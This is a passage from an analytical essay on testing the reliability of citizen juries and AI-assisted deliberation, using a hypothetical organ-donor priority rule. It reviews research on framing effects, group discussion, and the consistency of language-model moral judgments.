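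To measure how large this problem can be, Boerstler and colleagues simulated a judge who always allocated kidneys by the same list of rules. They then fitted a separate statistical model to the judge's choices in each session. The models from different sessions agreed on 89% of all possible pairs of patients, compared with 80% for the real participants. More than half of the participants' apparent inconsistency therefore came from the method and the limited number of choices used to fit each model.

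### Mistakes that every run shares

Even a process with a high ratio can be consistently wrong. If Process A gave 9 to white patients and 2 to black patients in every run, it would be consistent and would discriminate very well in the statistical sense. Rerunning a process can expose only mistakes that differ from run to run. Rawls used stability in much the same limited way, as a condition a judgment must meet before it counts as evidence.

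To measure how much a verdict depends on chance, organisers should keep everything except the jurors the same, as the organisers of the AI and patient records juries tried to do. But if a witness gives every jury the same false figure for the number of extra kidneys, the juries' agreement will look like confirmation. To find such mistakes, organisers have to change the things the juries have in common.

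The ministry could first hold two identical juries to see how much the verdict varies by chance. If both rejected the donor rule, it could hold three more, each with different witnesses, different facilitators and a briefing by a different writer. If each verdict were a coin toss, all five juries would agree only one time in 16, and no single witness or briefing could explain their agreement. With an AI system, switching to another company's model would similarly remove some of the shared mistakes.

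Some assumptions are so widespread that changing the witnesses or jurors would not remove them. For example, all the jurors, witnesses and organisers might assume that only legal residents belong on the waiting list. The ministry could then hold 50 juries on who should have priority without anyone asking about the patients who were left off the list.

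## Experiments that change the wording

All fifty juries could also hear the question in the same words. The ministry's survey asked whether registered donors should get priority for a transplant. It could have asked whether people who have not registered should wait longer, which describes the same rule. If approval then fell from 62% to 44%, the ministry would know, without needing a view on organ donation, that many answers depended on the phrasing. It could then check whether the phrasing matters less after four days of evidence and discussion.

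### Deciding that two wordings ask the same thing

The test needs a change of wording that affects how someone describes a rule or an action, but nothing that bears on whether it is right. *Do Framing Effects Make Moral Intuitions Unreliable?* (Demaree-Cotton, 2016) gives a clear example, hearing a dilemma in a Scottish accent. If a listener's verdict depends on the accent, one of her two possible verdicts is mistaken, even if nobody knows which.

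The changes that worry pollsters are less clear. Pollsters have known since the 1940s that more people will refuse to allow a thing than will forbid it, although the two seem the same. This may be because forbidding suggests a law with a penalty, whereas a hospital can fail to allow priority simply by having no rule about it. *Wording effects in moral judgments* reports a related difference. Across 15 short stories, people more readily called an act "wrong" or "inappropriate" than "forbidden" or "blameworthy". The effects were small, although *It's not right but it's permitted* describes the evidence on whether such terms are interchangeable as mixed.

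Changing a sentence from active to passive can also remove information. When "the hospital made her wait" becomes "she was made to wait," the sentence no longer identifies who was responsible. Readers lose nothing if the rest of the story names the hospital, but otherwise they may lack a fact they need.

In the two versions of the donor rule, "priority for registered donors" sounds like a reward and "a longer wait for everyone else" sounds like a penalty. Many people think it is worse to penalise someone than to withhold a reward. Which description fits depends on what an unregistered patient is entitled to without the rule, which is part of what people disagree about. An evaluator who calls the wordings equivalent may therefore seem to have taken a side. The best reply is that the rule puts the same patients in the same places in the queue under either wording. Someone who cares whether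 a rule penalises people has a reason to work out whether this one does, but no reason to approve it under one wording and reject it under the other.

Demaree-Cotton discusses an experiment by Nadelhoffer and Feltz in which 65% of people thought it permissible for "you" to divert a trolley, killing one person to save five, while 90% thought it permissible for "John" to do so. The philosopher Walter Sinnott-Armstrong treats this change of wording as morally irrelevant, which implies that some people made a mistake. Demaree-Cotton doubts that it is irrelevant, because readers know a good deal about their own motives and abilities and nothing about John's, so the different answers may not involve a mistake.

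The ministry cannot avoid such judgments entirely, but it can make them before it knows the results. It could ask a few readers of each version who would wait longer, by how much, and whether anyone would be punished. If the answers differ between versions, the versions convey different facts and need rewriting. It could then ask supporters and opponents of the rule whether both versions describe it fairly.

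### How far wording moves individual judgments

Demaree-Cotton's review estimates how often an irrelevant change would reverse someone's moral judgment. In an experiment by Haidt and Baron, people read two stories in which a man called Nick lies about a defect to sell his car, once to a stranger and once to a friend. Lying to the friend was judged worse by 88% of those who read the stranger story first, but by only 66% of those who read the friend story first. Demaree-Cotton concludes from this 22-point difference that 78% of people would have given the same answer in either order. Across 30 significant effects, the share who would have given the same answer averaged 80%. She thinks this is probably reliable enough for people to trust their moral judgments, at least until they find a reason not to.

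The 80% is better read as an upper limit. Suppose a new wording moves 30 people in 100 towards approval and 10 towards disapproval. An experiment that gives each wording to a separate group would find a gap of 20 points, even though the new wording changes 40 people's answers. Only experiments that show both versions to the same people can reveal how many change their answers. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2021), in *Moral framing effects within subjects*, tested four kinds of framing effect this way and concluded that the results strengthened the case against the reliability of some moral judgments.

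The review also contains little evidence about wording. Nearly all of its 30 effects come from changing the order of cases, which influences philosophers too. Only four come from wording, and they all compare "you" with a named person, the change that Demaree-Cotton thinks may be relevant.

In *Valence framing effects on moral judgments* (2021), McDonald, Graves and colleagues combined 146 experiments, with 49,564 participants, on the effect of wording in terms of good or bad outcomes, such as lives saved or lives lost. In experiments that showed each person one version, the average effect was 0.50 standard deviations (a measure of how much individual answers vary). They found signs that journals had published too few small studies with weak results, and correcting for this lowered the estimate to 0.22.

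If a question divides people evenly, an effect of 0.50 means that about 60% approve under one wording and 40% under the other, and an effect of 0.22 means about 54% and 46%. The larger effect is close to the average gap in Demaree-Cotton's review, although McDonald and colleagues present their results as evidence that moral judgments are less reliable than she suggests. Much of the dispute is therefore about how much unreliability is tolerable. In the ministry's case, the majority in favour of the donor rule would survive a shift of nine points but not one of 20.

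Neither estimate can easily be applied to the donor rule. McDonald and colleagues report that 207 of 243 comparisons used a version of the disease puzzle, whose framing also swayed philosophers. Effects were not significantly smaller when no lives were at stake (0.43 against 0.51), but only 25 comparisons tested such cases. Demaree-Cotton also cites research outside ethics in which framing influenced people less if they had strong opinions or a personal stake, so a respondent with a relative on dialysis may give the same answer however the ministry words the question.

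Counting changed verdicts can also miss part of the effect. *Reliable but not home free?* (2016) argues that framing can weaken or strengthen a judgment without reversing it. For example, jurors might vote 13 to 7 under both wordings but be much less sure under one, and the ministry would want to know that.

### Whether discussion removes the effect

In the best-known experiment on this question, reported in *Political Preference Formation* (2004), the political scientist James Druckman gave participants problems similar to the disease puzzle. Some answered alone after reading one version. Others also read the competing version, or discussed the problem in groups. Wording strongly affected those who answered alone. The effect largely disappeared among those who had read both versions and in groups whose members had read different versions. It persisted more in groups whose members had all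 read the same version.

A year earlier, Druckman and Kjersten Nelson had found a similar pattern with articles about campaign finance that stressed either free speech or special interests. Conversations eliminated the articles' effect when the participants had conflicting perspectives, but not when they shared a perspective.

These results suggest that people overcome framing effects by encountering another way of seeing the question, which discussion provides only if someone in the room has one. The ministry's 20 jurors all heard the same question, so they resemble Druckman's uniform groups in this respect. Druckman and Nelson also found that framing effects tend to fade quickly. A four-day jury could therefore appear to remove an effect that would have faded anyway, unless the organisers also question people who spent those four days at home.

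Aubin Calvert and Mark Warren argued in 2014 that minipublics can expose frames that ordinary politics leaves unexamined, if organisers design them for that purpose. This is plausible because jurors have time to ask why a question is framed as it is, and random selection brings together people who would not normally meet. But hearing from both sides may not be enough to expose a frame. If witnesses for and against the donor rule disagree only about how many extra kidneys it will produce, the jurors may not consider other issues, such as why some communities distrust hospitals too much to register.

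### Frames that the process adds

Organisers also introduce frames. In *Framing and power in public deliberation with climate change*, Blue and Dale (2016) draw on their work for a Canadian project, Alberta Climate Dialogue. Two of its citizen events framed climate change in terms of energy and cutting emissions, and another framed it in terms of water and adaptation. Blue and Dale argue that the choice of frame affects which experts the organisers invite and which solutions participants discuss. Their evidence is their own experience, so it shows how framing enters a process but not how much it changes the result.

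The question put to the two Greater Manchester juries on patient records involved many choices of wording. A board that included five of the researchers spent nine months refining it. Tully and colleagues report that the final version mentioned research on better treatments and checks that care was safe. It described the risk that someone might identify a patient as "small", and said that the health body would give others access only where it believed this was lawful and "in a good cause". A privacy campaigner could have started with the private companies that might ask for the data.

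Three of the four fixed answers began with "Yes", and a fifth option let jurors write their own. Of the 34 jurors, 33 chose one of the three "Yes" answers. No jury saw a different description or list of answers, so nobody can tell how much either contributed to that result.

The organisers also briefed the witnesses, asking two to keep to facts, one to argue for wider use of records, one to argue for more control by patients, and an ethicist to argue both ways. This is more careful than inviting experts without a brief, but the advocate of wider use spoke before his opponent at both juries. Reversing them at the second jury would have shown whether the order mattered.

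Recruitment also involved uneven framing. The organisers matched jurors to the public's views on privacy, using a survey question with two opposing statements. The statement in favour of sharing data included the safeguard "as long as I can opt out if I choose", but the statement against had no such qualification. People who wanted some sharing with strict limits could therefore agree more comfortably with the first.

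Whether people see an option alone or beside another can reverse their judgment too. Sager's *Moral preference reversals* reports six studies with 719 participants. When people judged actions separately, they rated killing one person directly to save many as worse than killing one indirectly to save a few. When they judged the two together, the ranking reversed. Similarly, a jury that considers the donor rule alone could reach a different view from one that compares it with a rule that uses registration only to break ties.

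### Measuring the wording gap

The ministry can summarise the effect of a rewording on a group as

wording gap = | share approving under wording A − share approving under wording B |

and measure it before and after the process. Suppose that it recruits 200 people for ten juries and randomly gives five juries each wording. The following figures are invented:

| | "Registered donors get priority" | "People who have not registered wait longer" | Wording gap |
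|---|---|---|---|
| First morning | 62% | 44% | 18 points |
| Last day | 38% | 33% | 5 points |

The gap has shrunk by 13 points. This measure concerns only the difference between the columns, so the fall in approval does not count for or against the process.

With 100 jurors per wording, the gap on the last day has a standard error of about 7 points if their votes are independent. If votes within a jury have a correlation of only 0.1, the standard error rises to nearly 12 points, and the true gap could easily still be 18 points. A firm result would require dozens of juries, which few ministries could afford. Small groups that meet online or use an AI drafting system are a more realistic start.

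A small gap can also mislead when nearly everyone agrees. If approval fell to 4% under one wording and 2% under the other, the gap would be only two points, but the odds of approval would still be about twice as high under the first wording, as they were on the first morning, when the gap was 18 points. It is therefore sensible to report the odds ratio as well.

The most serious error is to change the wording only on the questionnaire. Suppose that all ten juries receive a briefing called "Rewarding donors" and hear from witnesses who talk about rewards. On the last day, both halves may give the same answer because they have all adopted the ministry's frame. The process would then appear to have removed a framing effect when it had actually spread that effect to every jury. Each half should therefore receive its own wording throughout, including in the briefing, the instructions to witnesses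 and the answer options. If the two sets of juries still agree, their discussions have probably overcome the difference in wording.

### Rewording questions for AI models

Researchers can put thousands of reworded questions to a language model at little cost. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, used 2,939 stories from a Reddit forum where people ask strangers whether they behaved badly. Four models judged whether the narrator, the other person, both or neither was at fault, or said they could not tell. Another model rewrote the stories. Two reviewers checked 100 of the new versions and judged that all kept the original moral conflict.

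The table shows how often a change altered the verdict, averaged over the four models. The last three rows are based on 100 unaltered stories.

| Change | Verdicts that changed |
|---|---|
| Small edits, such as a different time of day | 7.5% |
| An added remark, such as "I don't think I did anything wrong here" | 10.8% |
| The story retold from another point of view | 24.3% |
| The same instructions in a different part of the prompt | 22.5% |
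| An explanation before the verdict instead of after it | 22.8% |
| No instructions, only the story | 55.0% |

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva attribute the effect of small edits largely to randomness, because the models' verdicts varied on 8.3% of stories even when the text stayed the same. This seems to overstate the role of randomness. The 8.3% counts every story on which any of three runs differed from the others, and a single new run would differ from the majority less often than that. The small edits probably had some effect of their own.

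The point-of-view result does not isolate the effect of perspective, because the rewritten stories also dropped the forum's vocabulary. Demaree-Cotton's objection applies here too, since a careful reader might trust an outside narrator more than a man defending himself. Changes in verdict caused by moving the instructions are harder to excuse, because the position of the instructions has no bearing on who behaved badly. The 55% figure is the least certain. The models in that condition gave free-form advice, which another model had to translate into a verdict. When two people did the same for a sample of answers, they agreed only 66% of the time.

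Longer reasoning did not solve the problem, as four models designed to reason at length before answering still changed 19.4% of their verdicts. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may be more consistent. But other researchers have found similar weaknesses. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) cites a 2025 paper by Oh and Demberg in which trivial formatting changes affected models' moral judgments. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), models match people's judgments well when prompted in some languages and poorly in others.

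These experiments test a model's own verdicts, not statements that it drafts for a group. The evaluations of the Habermas Machine mainly measured whether people endorsed its statements, so it remains unclear how much rewording the question would change them. The ministry could find out by running the system 100 times with each version of the donor question while keeping the participants' paragraphs the same. To test the worry that such systems serve fluent writers better, it could also rewrite one participant's paragraph in less polished English, without changing her view, and see whether her view gets less weight in the statement.

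*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* proposes letting participants themselves request alternative framings, and requiring every draft to name the value conflicts it leaves unresolved. The design has no results so far, but rewording the question would be a good way to test it.

### Steady answers and relevant details

A process may give the same judgment under different wordings because its members understand the question, or because they hardly read it. Someone who ignores the difference between killing and letting die may give the same answer to every version of a dilemma, but many philosophers would say he has missed what matters most.

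The line between changing a story's wording and changing its facts is thin. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva added remarks such as "This isn't the first time I've reacted this way" to the stories. That is a relevant fact about the narrator, and a model that ignored it would be a worse judge, so they accept that a changed verdict may be a reasonable response to new information. By contrast, in a story about a man who had questioned his girlfriend's choice of caffeinated tea, they changed the ending so that he said he had done nothing wrong instead of asking whether he had. Three of the four models then started blaming him, although the new ending adds very little information about what he did.

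The ministry should therefore combine rewordings with changes to the rule that ought to matter. An altered rule could exempt people whose medical history prevents them from donating, or give priority to patients who register after they fall ill. A good process would give the same answer to both wordings of the original rule and be able to give a different one to the altered rules. As with the discrimination ratio for repeated runs, the test is fair only if both sides consider the changes important. Both would, for example, if the altered rule gave priority only to the health minister's relatives.

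If jurors' first votes differ between the two wordings, each version may have drawn attention to a relevant detail that the other left in the background. People who read that unregistered patients "wait longer" may think of a cousin who cannot donate, while people who read about "priority" may think of generosity. On the second day, the ministry can show every juror both versions and let them argue about which is fairer. If their votes still depend on which version they read first, the ministry should publish the result for each version instead of a single percentage.

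## Experiments that measure what discussion does to judgments

Rewording a question can show that a verdict depends on phrasing, but not whether discussion brings people closer to the right answer. Researchers can measure that only when they know the answer, so some of them ask groups to estimate quantities, such as the height of the Eiffel Tower. Others give groups moral dilemmas and record which way their judgments move. In many of these experiments, people answer alone, discuss the question in a small group, agree on an answer, and then answer alone again. Because the designs are so similar, researchers can compare how discussion affects estimates with how it affects moral judgments.

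### Small groups and general knowledge

*Aggregated knowledge from a small number of debates* (Navajas, Niella and colleagues, 2017; journal version 2018) describes an experiment at a TEDx event in Buenos Aires. The speaker asked an audience of 5,180 people eight general-knowledge questions and gave them 20 seconds for each. People then formed groups of five and discussed four of the questions, with one minute to agree on each answer. Finally, everyone answered all eight questions again alone.

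The average of four group answers had 49% less error than the average of 1,400 individual first answers. Having a second try does not explain this, because on the four questions that nobody discussed, the second answers were less than 3% better than the first. The groups also did better than if they had followed a simple rule, such as taking the middle answer or trusting the most confident member. In a repeat with 100 students, the participants mostly said they had shared arguments and reasoned together.

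This is good evidence that discussion can add something a poll cannot, at least on factual questions. The main weakness is that the analysis covers only 280 of 946 possible groups, because many groups were missing an answer sheet. Groups whose members all handed in their sheets may have taken the task more seriously.

The result gives less support to a single jury. One group's answer was not significantly more accurate than the average of its five members' first answers. Discussion made answers more alike within each group but moved the groups' answers further apart, and the large gain came from averaging the answers of several groups, whose errors partly cancelled out. The ministry could copy this method by asking several juries how many months of extra priority a donor should get, but not by asking one jury to vote yes or no.

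*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) cites two studies on political bias. Becker and colleagues (2019) found that social influence made estimates more accurate and less polarised despite political biases, while Baccini and colleagues (2023) found that the outcome depends on how strong the bias is.

### Small groups of AI models

Barrera-Lemarchand, Sigman and Navajas (2026), in *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds*, repeated the design with language models. Every group contained the same three small models, one each from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, which exchanged short, chat-style messages for up to ten rounds.

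In the first study, the models estimated the number of plastic disks in 14 photographs of a jar. The researchers measured error as

(log₁₀ estimate − log₁₀ true number)²

so that guessing 200 when the answer is 100 counts as badly as guessing 50. Across 167 groups, the average of the three first guesses had an error of 0.195, and the answer the group agreed on had an error of 0.164. The gain is real but modest. It means that a typical answer went from being wrong by a factor of about 2.8 to being wrong by a factor of about 2.5.

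The second study is closer to a question of judgment. The models rated 100 papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, which had chosen half of them for oral presentation and rejected the other half. The researchers scored the ratings with the Brier score, the squared difference between the predicted probability of acceptance and the outcome, which is 1 for an accepted paper and 0 for a rejected one. Across 600 groups, the agreed rating was on average slightly closer to the conference's decision than the mean of the group's first ratings.

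Barrera-Lemarchand and colleagues acknowledge that the conference's decisions are unreliable. A better score shows that discussion helped the models predict what reviewers decided, not that the reviewers were right. MedEthEx had a similar limit, since it could only copy the ethicist who trained it. The comparison also leaves out papers that the conference accepted but did not choose for a talk, which are probably the hardest to judge.

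Discussion helped only when the models were different. Groups of three copies of one model did no better than the average of that model's separate answers. Even the mixed groups did worse than the best model alone, which was Google's for the disks and Anthropic's for the papers. Barrera-Lemarchand and colleagues conclude that a mixed group is useful because nobody knows beforehand which member will be best. On a moral question nobody could find out afterwards either, which strengthens the case for a mixed group but also increases the risk that the group will talk its best member out of a correct answer.

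The study used small, cheap models, and the researchers leave open whether the strongest ones would gain anything from talking to each other.

### Human groups and the greater good

Psychologists call a judgment "utilitarian" if it accepts breaking a moral rule to produce more benefit overall. In *Moral Decisions in (and for) Groups*, Keshmirian (2021) tested whether groups are more utilitarian than individuals. She and her colleagues published this work as an article in 2022. In Munich, 73 people in 16 groups read 16 stories in which the main character always chose the greater benefit. Half were standard sacrificial dilemmas and half were new stories closer to everyday life, some about failing to act. Participants rated how acceptable the choice was from 1 to 7, discussed eight of the stories for three minutes each, agreed on a rating, and then rated all 16 again alone.

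She compared three explanations, which predict different results:

| Explanation | Group's judgment | Private judgment afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| People want to look principled in front of others | Less utilitarian | Same as at the start |
| Sharing the decision makes it less stressful | More utilitarian | Same as at the start |
| Discussion gives people reasons | More utilitarian | Stays close to the group's |

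The groups were more utilitarian than their members alone, with about 45% greater odds of giving a higher rating. But the members' private ratings after the discussion were the same as before it, which fits the stress explanation. The experiment did not measure stress, so something else that affects people only while they are in a group could also be responsible.

In Buenos Aires, by contrast, people kept much of what they had gained from the discussion, and their individual error fell by 31%. This difference is another reason for the ministry to ask its jurors for private answers as well as a joint verdict.

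It is uncertain whether discussion makes groups more utilitarian. Germar's *Compromising on Moral Issues* reports two preregistered studies in which participants rated how acceptable and how morally required both options were in ten dilemmas. Groups did not become more utilitarian. They rated both options as more acceptable and less clearly required, which Germar calls the "least common denominator". Their judgments also moved towards the majority's view, and this time the members' private judgments changed too.

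Germar's result suggests another explanation for the Munich experiment, in which participants rated only the utilitarian choice. If groups become more tolerant of every option, they will also rate the utilitarian one as more acceptable, and this will look like a shift towards utilitarian judgment. Having participants rate both options would have distinguished the two explanations.

*Moral-dilemma judgments by individuals and groups* found that groups were more sensitive to consequences than individuals were, and no less sensitive to moral rules. It used a statistical model that separates these two sensitivities from each other and from a general preference for doing nothing. Researchers can tell the three apart by varying the dilemma. For example, when the harm of acting exceeds the benefit, someone who cares about consequences will refuse to act, whereas someone who simply likes to act will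 not.

Thinking harder alone seems to strengthen different moral considerations than discussion does. PsyPost reports experiments in which people who had to think about their reasons became more sensitive to moral rules, but not to consequences. Both methods are supposed to refine raw opinion, but to say which of them improved people's judgments, an evaluator would first have to decide how much weight to give rules relative to consequences.

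### AI groups and the same dilemmas

In *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One*, Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues (2025) looked for the same shift in six language models. Copies of one model discussed each dilemma in pairs or threes for six rounds. In a later conference poster on the study, Keshmirian and colleagues report a clear shift in "personal" dilemmas, where someone harms a victim directly, for example by pushing him. The odds of a higher rating were about 1.9 times as high after discussion as when the model judged alone. They found no significant change in "impersonal" dilemmas, where the harm is indirect, for example by flipping a switch.

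The models' ratings moved in the same direction as those of the people in Munich, but the causes seem to differ. The human shift came from greater attention to consequences. The AI shift came from less attention to moral rules or from greater impartiality between strangers and people close to the decision-maker, depending on the model. An evaluator who saw only the final ratings would wrongly conclude that the AI groups were reasoning as human groups do.

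Discussion among copies of a single model did not make their judgments about disks or papers more accurate, but it did change their moral judgments about dilemmas. The experiments used different models, so the comparison is only suggestive. If it holds, discussion can change a moral verdict without adding information, so the change is not evidence that the group has learned anything.

Keshmirian and colleagues call the shift "concerning" and imagine groups of medical AI systems that become willing to sacrifice a patient for the greater good. A committed utilitarian would regard some of the same changes as progress. Anyone can count how often the ratings rise without taking a moral position, but judging the rise to be concerning requires one.

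### Facts that disappear during discussion

Agreement means less if a group reaches it by forgetting why its members disagreed. In *The Deliberative Illusion*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested whether groups of AI agents do this. A language model split 710 disputed moral stories from a Reddit forum and 1,044 news articles on public issues into short factual statements, and marked as "critical" those whose omission could change someone's answer. Each agent received some of the facts and a starting position of yes or no, and the agents then exchanged views for three rounds.

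At the start, the agents together mentioned nearly all the critical facts. By the end, the share that at least one agent still mentioned had fallen by 22 to 72 percentage points, depending on the model, the subject and which agents could see each other's messages. Most of the loss came from the discussion. On the news articles, the share fell by 19 points when agents based on OpenAI's GPT-4.1 rewrote their own statements three times without seeing anyone else's, and by 68 points when they discussed them.

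The agents' positions also converged. Wan and colleagues measured this with entropy, which for a group with a share p answering yes is

H = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p)

With logarithms to base 2, a group of four that splits two against two has an entropy of 1, a three-to-one split gives 0.81, and a unanimous group has 0. Entropy fell in each round. Telling agents to be stubborn kept their positions more varied but hardly helped them retain facts, so a group can continue to disagree even after it has lost the evidence behind its disagreements.

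This result comes partly from the design. After the first statement, each agent saw only its own previous paragraph and those of the others, not its original list of facts, so any fact that nobody repeated was lost. Human jurors can go back to their briefing papers. Wan and colleagues suggest giving the agents a shared record of the evidence, which would be easy to test. The labels marking which facts were critical are also uncertain, since human reviewers agreed with them only about 77% of the time.

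The method would still be useful to the ministry. Supporters and opponents of the donor rule could agree on a list of 20 facts in the briefing, and an assistant could check which ones appear in the jury's reasons. If the jury never mentions people whose illness rules out donation, its verdict may still be right, but the ministry would have good reason to send it back.

### What near-unanimous cases can stand in for

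To test whether losing facts leads to worse verdicts, Wan and colleagues needed moral cases with a clear answer, so they selected 100 stories on which more than 45 human raters had almost all agreed. They kept the stories that a single model judged correctly when it had all the facts, then gave them to AI groups. The groups' majority verdict was wrong in 19.2% of these cases.

That is a worrying failure rate on easy questions, but the cause is uncertain. The agents began with assigned positions, so some may have had to argue for the wrong answer, which could have misled the others even if no facts had been lost. The test also used only stories that the single model got right, so discussion could lower accuracy but not raise it. A fairer test would include the stories the single model got wrong and count how many the group corrected.

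Near-unanimous cases work like Estlund's "primary bads" because nearly everyone accepts the answer. They can be more informative than they seem, since the process in this experiment failed about one time in five, when one might expect almost any process to pass. Recognizing that failure rate as a problem doesn't require a theory of ethics.

Passing would be much weaker evidence. Nearly all the considerations in an easy case point the same way, so a group could answer every easy question correctly and still be hopeless at hard cases, which require people to weigh considerations against each other. The donor rule is hard because it would probably save lives but would also penalise some people who have done nothing wrong.

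The standard is also a problem. The raters read a story online and gave their opinion, so the "right" answer was raw opinion with very little disagreement. A jury that improved on raw opinion would therefore score lower, as it would in a survey of outsiders who know nothing about the discussion.

The ministry could guard against local prejudices by recruiting raters from several countries and generations and using only the cases they all agree on, but this would leave even fewer cases that resemble the donor rule.

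### Scoring for social bias

Another approach replaces moral quality with something a computer can score. In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) used a benchmark for social bias to compare principles written by the public with principles written by a company. The researchers, from Anthropic and the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project, asked 1,002 American adults to propose and vote on rules for an AI chatbot. After removing duplicates and unsuitable entries, they had 275 statements.

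The researchers selected statements for agreement across opinion groups, not just overall popularity. An algorithm divided the voters into two groups, and each statement's score was the estimated share of one group that agreed with it multiplied by the estimated share of the other. A statement with 86% support in both groups scores 0.74, while one with 98% in one group and 60% in the other scores 0.59. The researchers kept statements that scored above about 0.72, a threshold they set so that the public list would contain as many ideas as Anthropic's own.

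They then trained one model on the public principles and another on Anthropic's. The two did equally well on tests of language and mathematics, but the publicly guided model had lower bias scores on all nine social characteristics covered by the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering. A typical question in this benchmark describes two people from different social groups and leaves out the information needed to answer. For example, a young woman and an elderly man both telephone a help desk, and the question is which of them could not use a computer. The right answer is that nobody can tell. For such questions,

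bias = (1 − accuracy) × (2s − 1)

where s is the share of the model's wrong answers that fit the stereotype. If a model names someone in 20 questions out of 100, and 15 of those answers fit the stereotype, its bias is 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1.

Neither list of principles was written to do well on this benchmark, so the result is more informative than a score on a test they were optimised for. But the benchmark reflects its designers' moral judgments. They decided that guessing from someone's group is wrong, even when the guess would usually be correct. Most people accept this for help desks, but many also accept that insurers charge young drivers more. The designers also decided which characteristics deserve protection. Others might care more about free speech, which was among the examples Huang and colleagues showed participants, and a benchmark for willingness to discuss offensive subjects might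 have ranked the two models differently.

A ministry that wanted a measurable stand-in for the quality of a donor policy would face the same choice. It could score each jury's proposal by the number of extra transplants expected. More transplants are a reasonable goal, but a proposal that gave absolute priority to registered donors might then score higher than one that protected people who cannot donate, and the choice of scoring rule would have settled the question the jury met to discuss.

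The experiment has two further limits as evidence about refinement. Participants proposed and voted on statements but did not discuss them face to face or hear witnesses, so the experiment compares the public with a company rather than considered judgment with raw opinion. The researchers also trained only one model on each list, so a second training run might have produced a smaller or larger difference.

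### From questions with answers to questions without

Success in the experiments on disks and general knowledge would matter more to the ministry if it were a reason to trust discussion on moral questions. Barrera-Lemarchand and colleagues cautiously make this inference, writing that if discussion improves the judgment of small models where the truth is known, "it may do the same in domains where it is unknown". They then tested the inference on other tasks, including predictions for the 2026 football World Cup, and discussion helped again. But the researchers could eventually check those answers too, so the tests do not show whether discussion helps on questions that nobody can check.

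The argument for expecting discussion to improve moral judgments is that its benefits seem general. People notice mistakes, pool what they know and drop answers they cannot defend, and they can do this on questions other than the height of a tower. The benefit appeared in people and in AI models, and for both physical quantities and expert verdicts. Moral disputes also include factual questions, such as how many extra kidneys the donor rule would produce, and groups should be able to improve their answers to these.

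The argument against extending these findings to moral judgments is that in a factual discussion, the person who is right can show it. Someone who remembers that the Eiffel Tower is about as tall as an 80-storey building can quickly convince the others. Navajas and colleagues limit their conclusion to general knowledge, where it is easy to judge whether a group's answer is correct and nobody has a reason to vote strategically. A juror with the best view on fairness may have no comparable way to show that it is best. The Munich result adds to this doubt, because people kept the group's factual judgment but not its moral one.

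Better facts do not guarantee better verdicts, either. Suppose that the right answer on the donor rule depends on one factual question and one question of value, and that a mistake on either reverses the verdict. If a jury gets the fact right with probability f and the value right with probability v, and the two are independent, its chance of reaching the right verdict is

f × v + (1 − f) × (1 − v)

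The second term covers juries whose two mistakes cancel out. Suppose discussion raises f from 0.7 to 0.9. The chance of a right verdict rises from 54% to 58% if v is 0.6, but falls from 46% to 42% if v is 0.4, because the jury more often applies a bad value judgment to accurate information. Learning the facts helps only if v is above one half. Condorcet's theorem is so hard to apply to moral questions because it requires the same condition.

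The experiments on factual questions are still relevant. If a process made people worse at estimating quantities, the ministry would have a strong reason not to use it for the donor rule, where quantities matter. If the process made people better at estimating, that would be weaker evidence in its favor, and its weight would depend on how much of the dispute is factual. The improvement should count for a good deal if most opponents think the rule would produce no extra kidneys, and for very little if both sides accept the same forecast and disagree about fairness.

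To find out which case it faces, the ministry could ask each juror, on the first morning and the last afternoon, to estimate the number of extra kidneys and say whether the rule is right. If the jurors who changed their verdicts were mostly those whose estimates had improved, learning the facts would plausibly explain the change. If jurors whose estimates had been accurate from the start changed their views just as much, the ministry should look for another cause, such as a new argument about fairness or the comfort of sharing responsibility with 19 other people.
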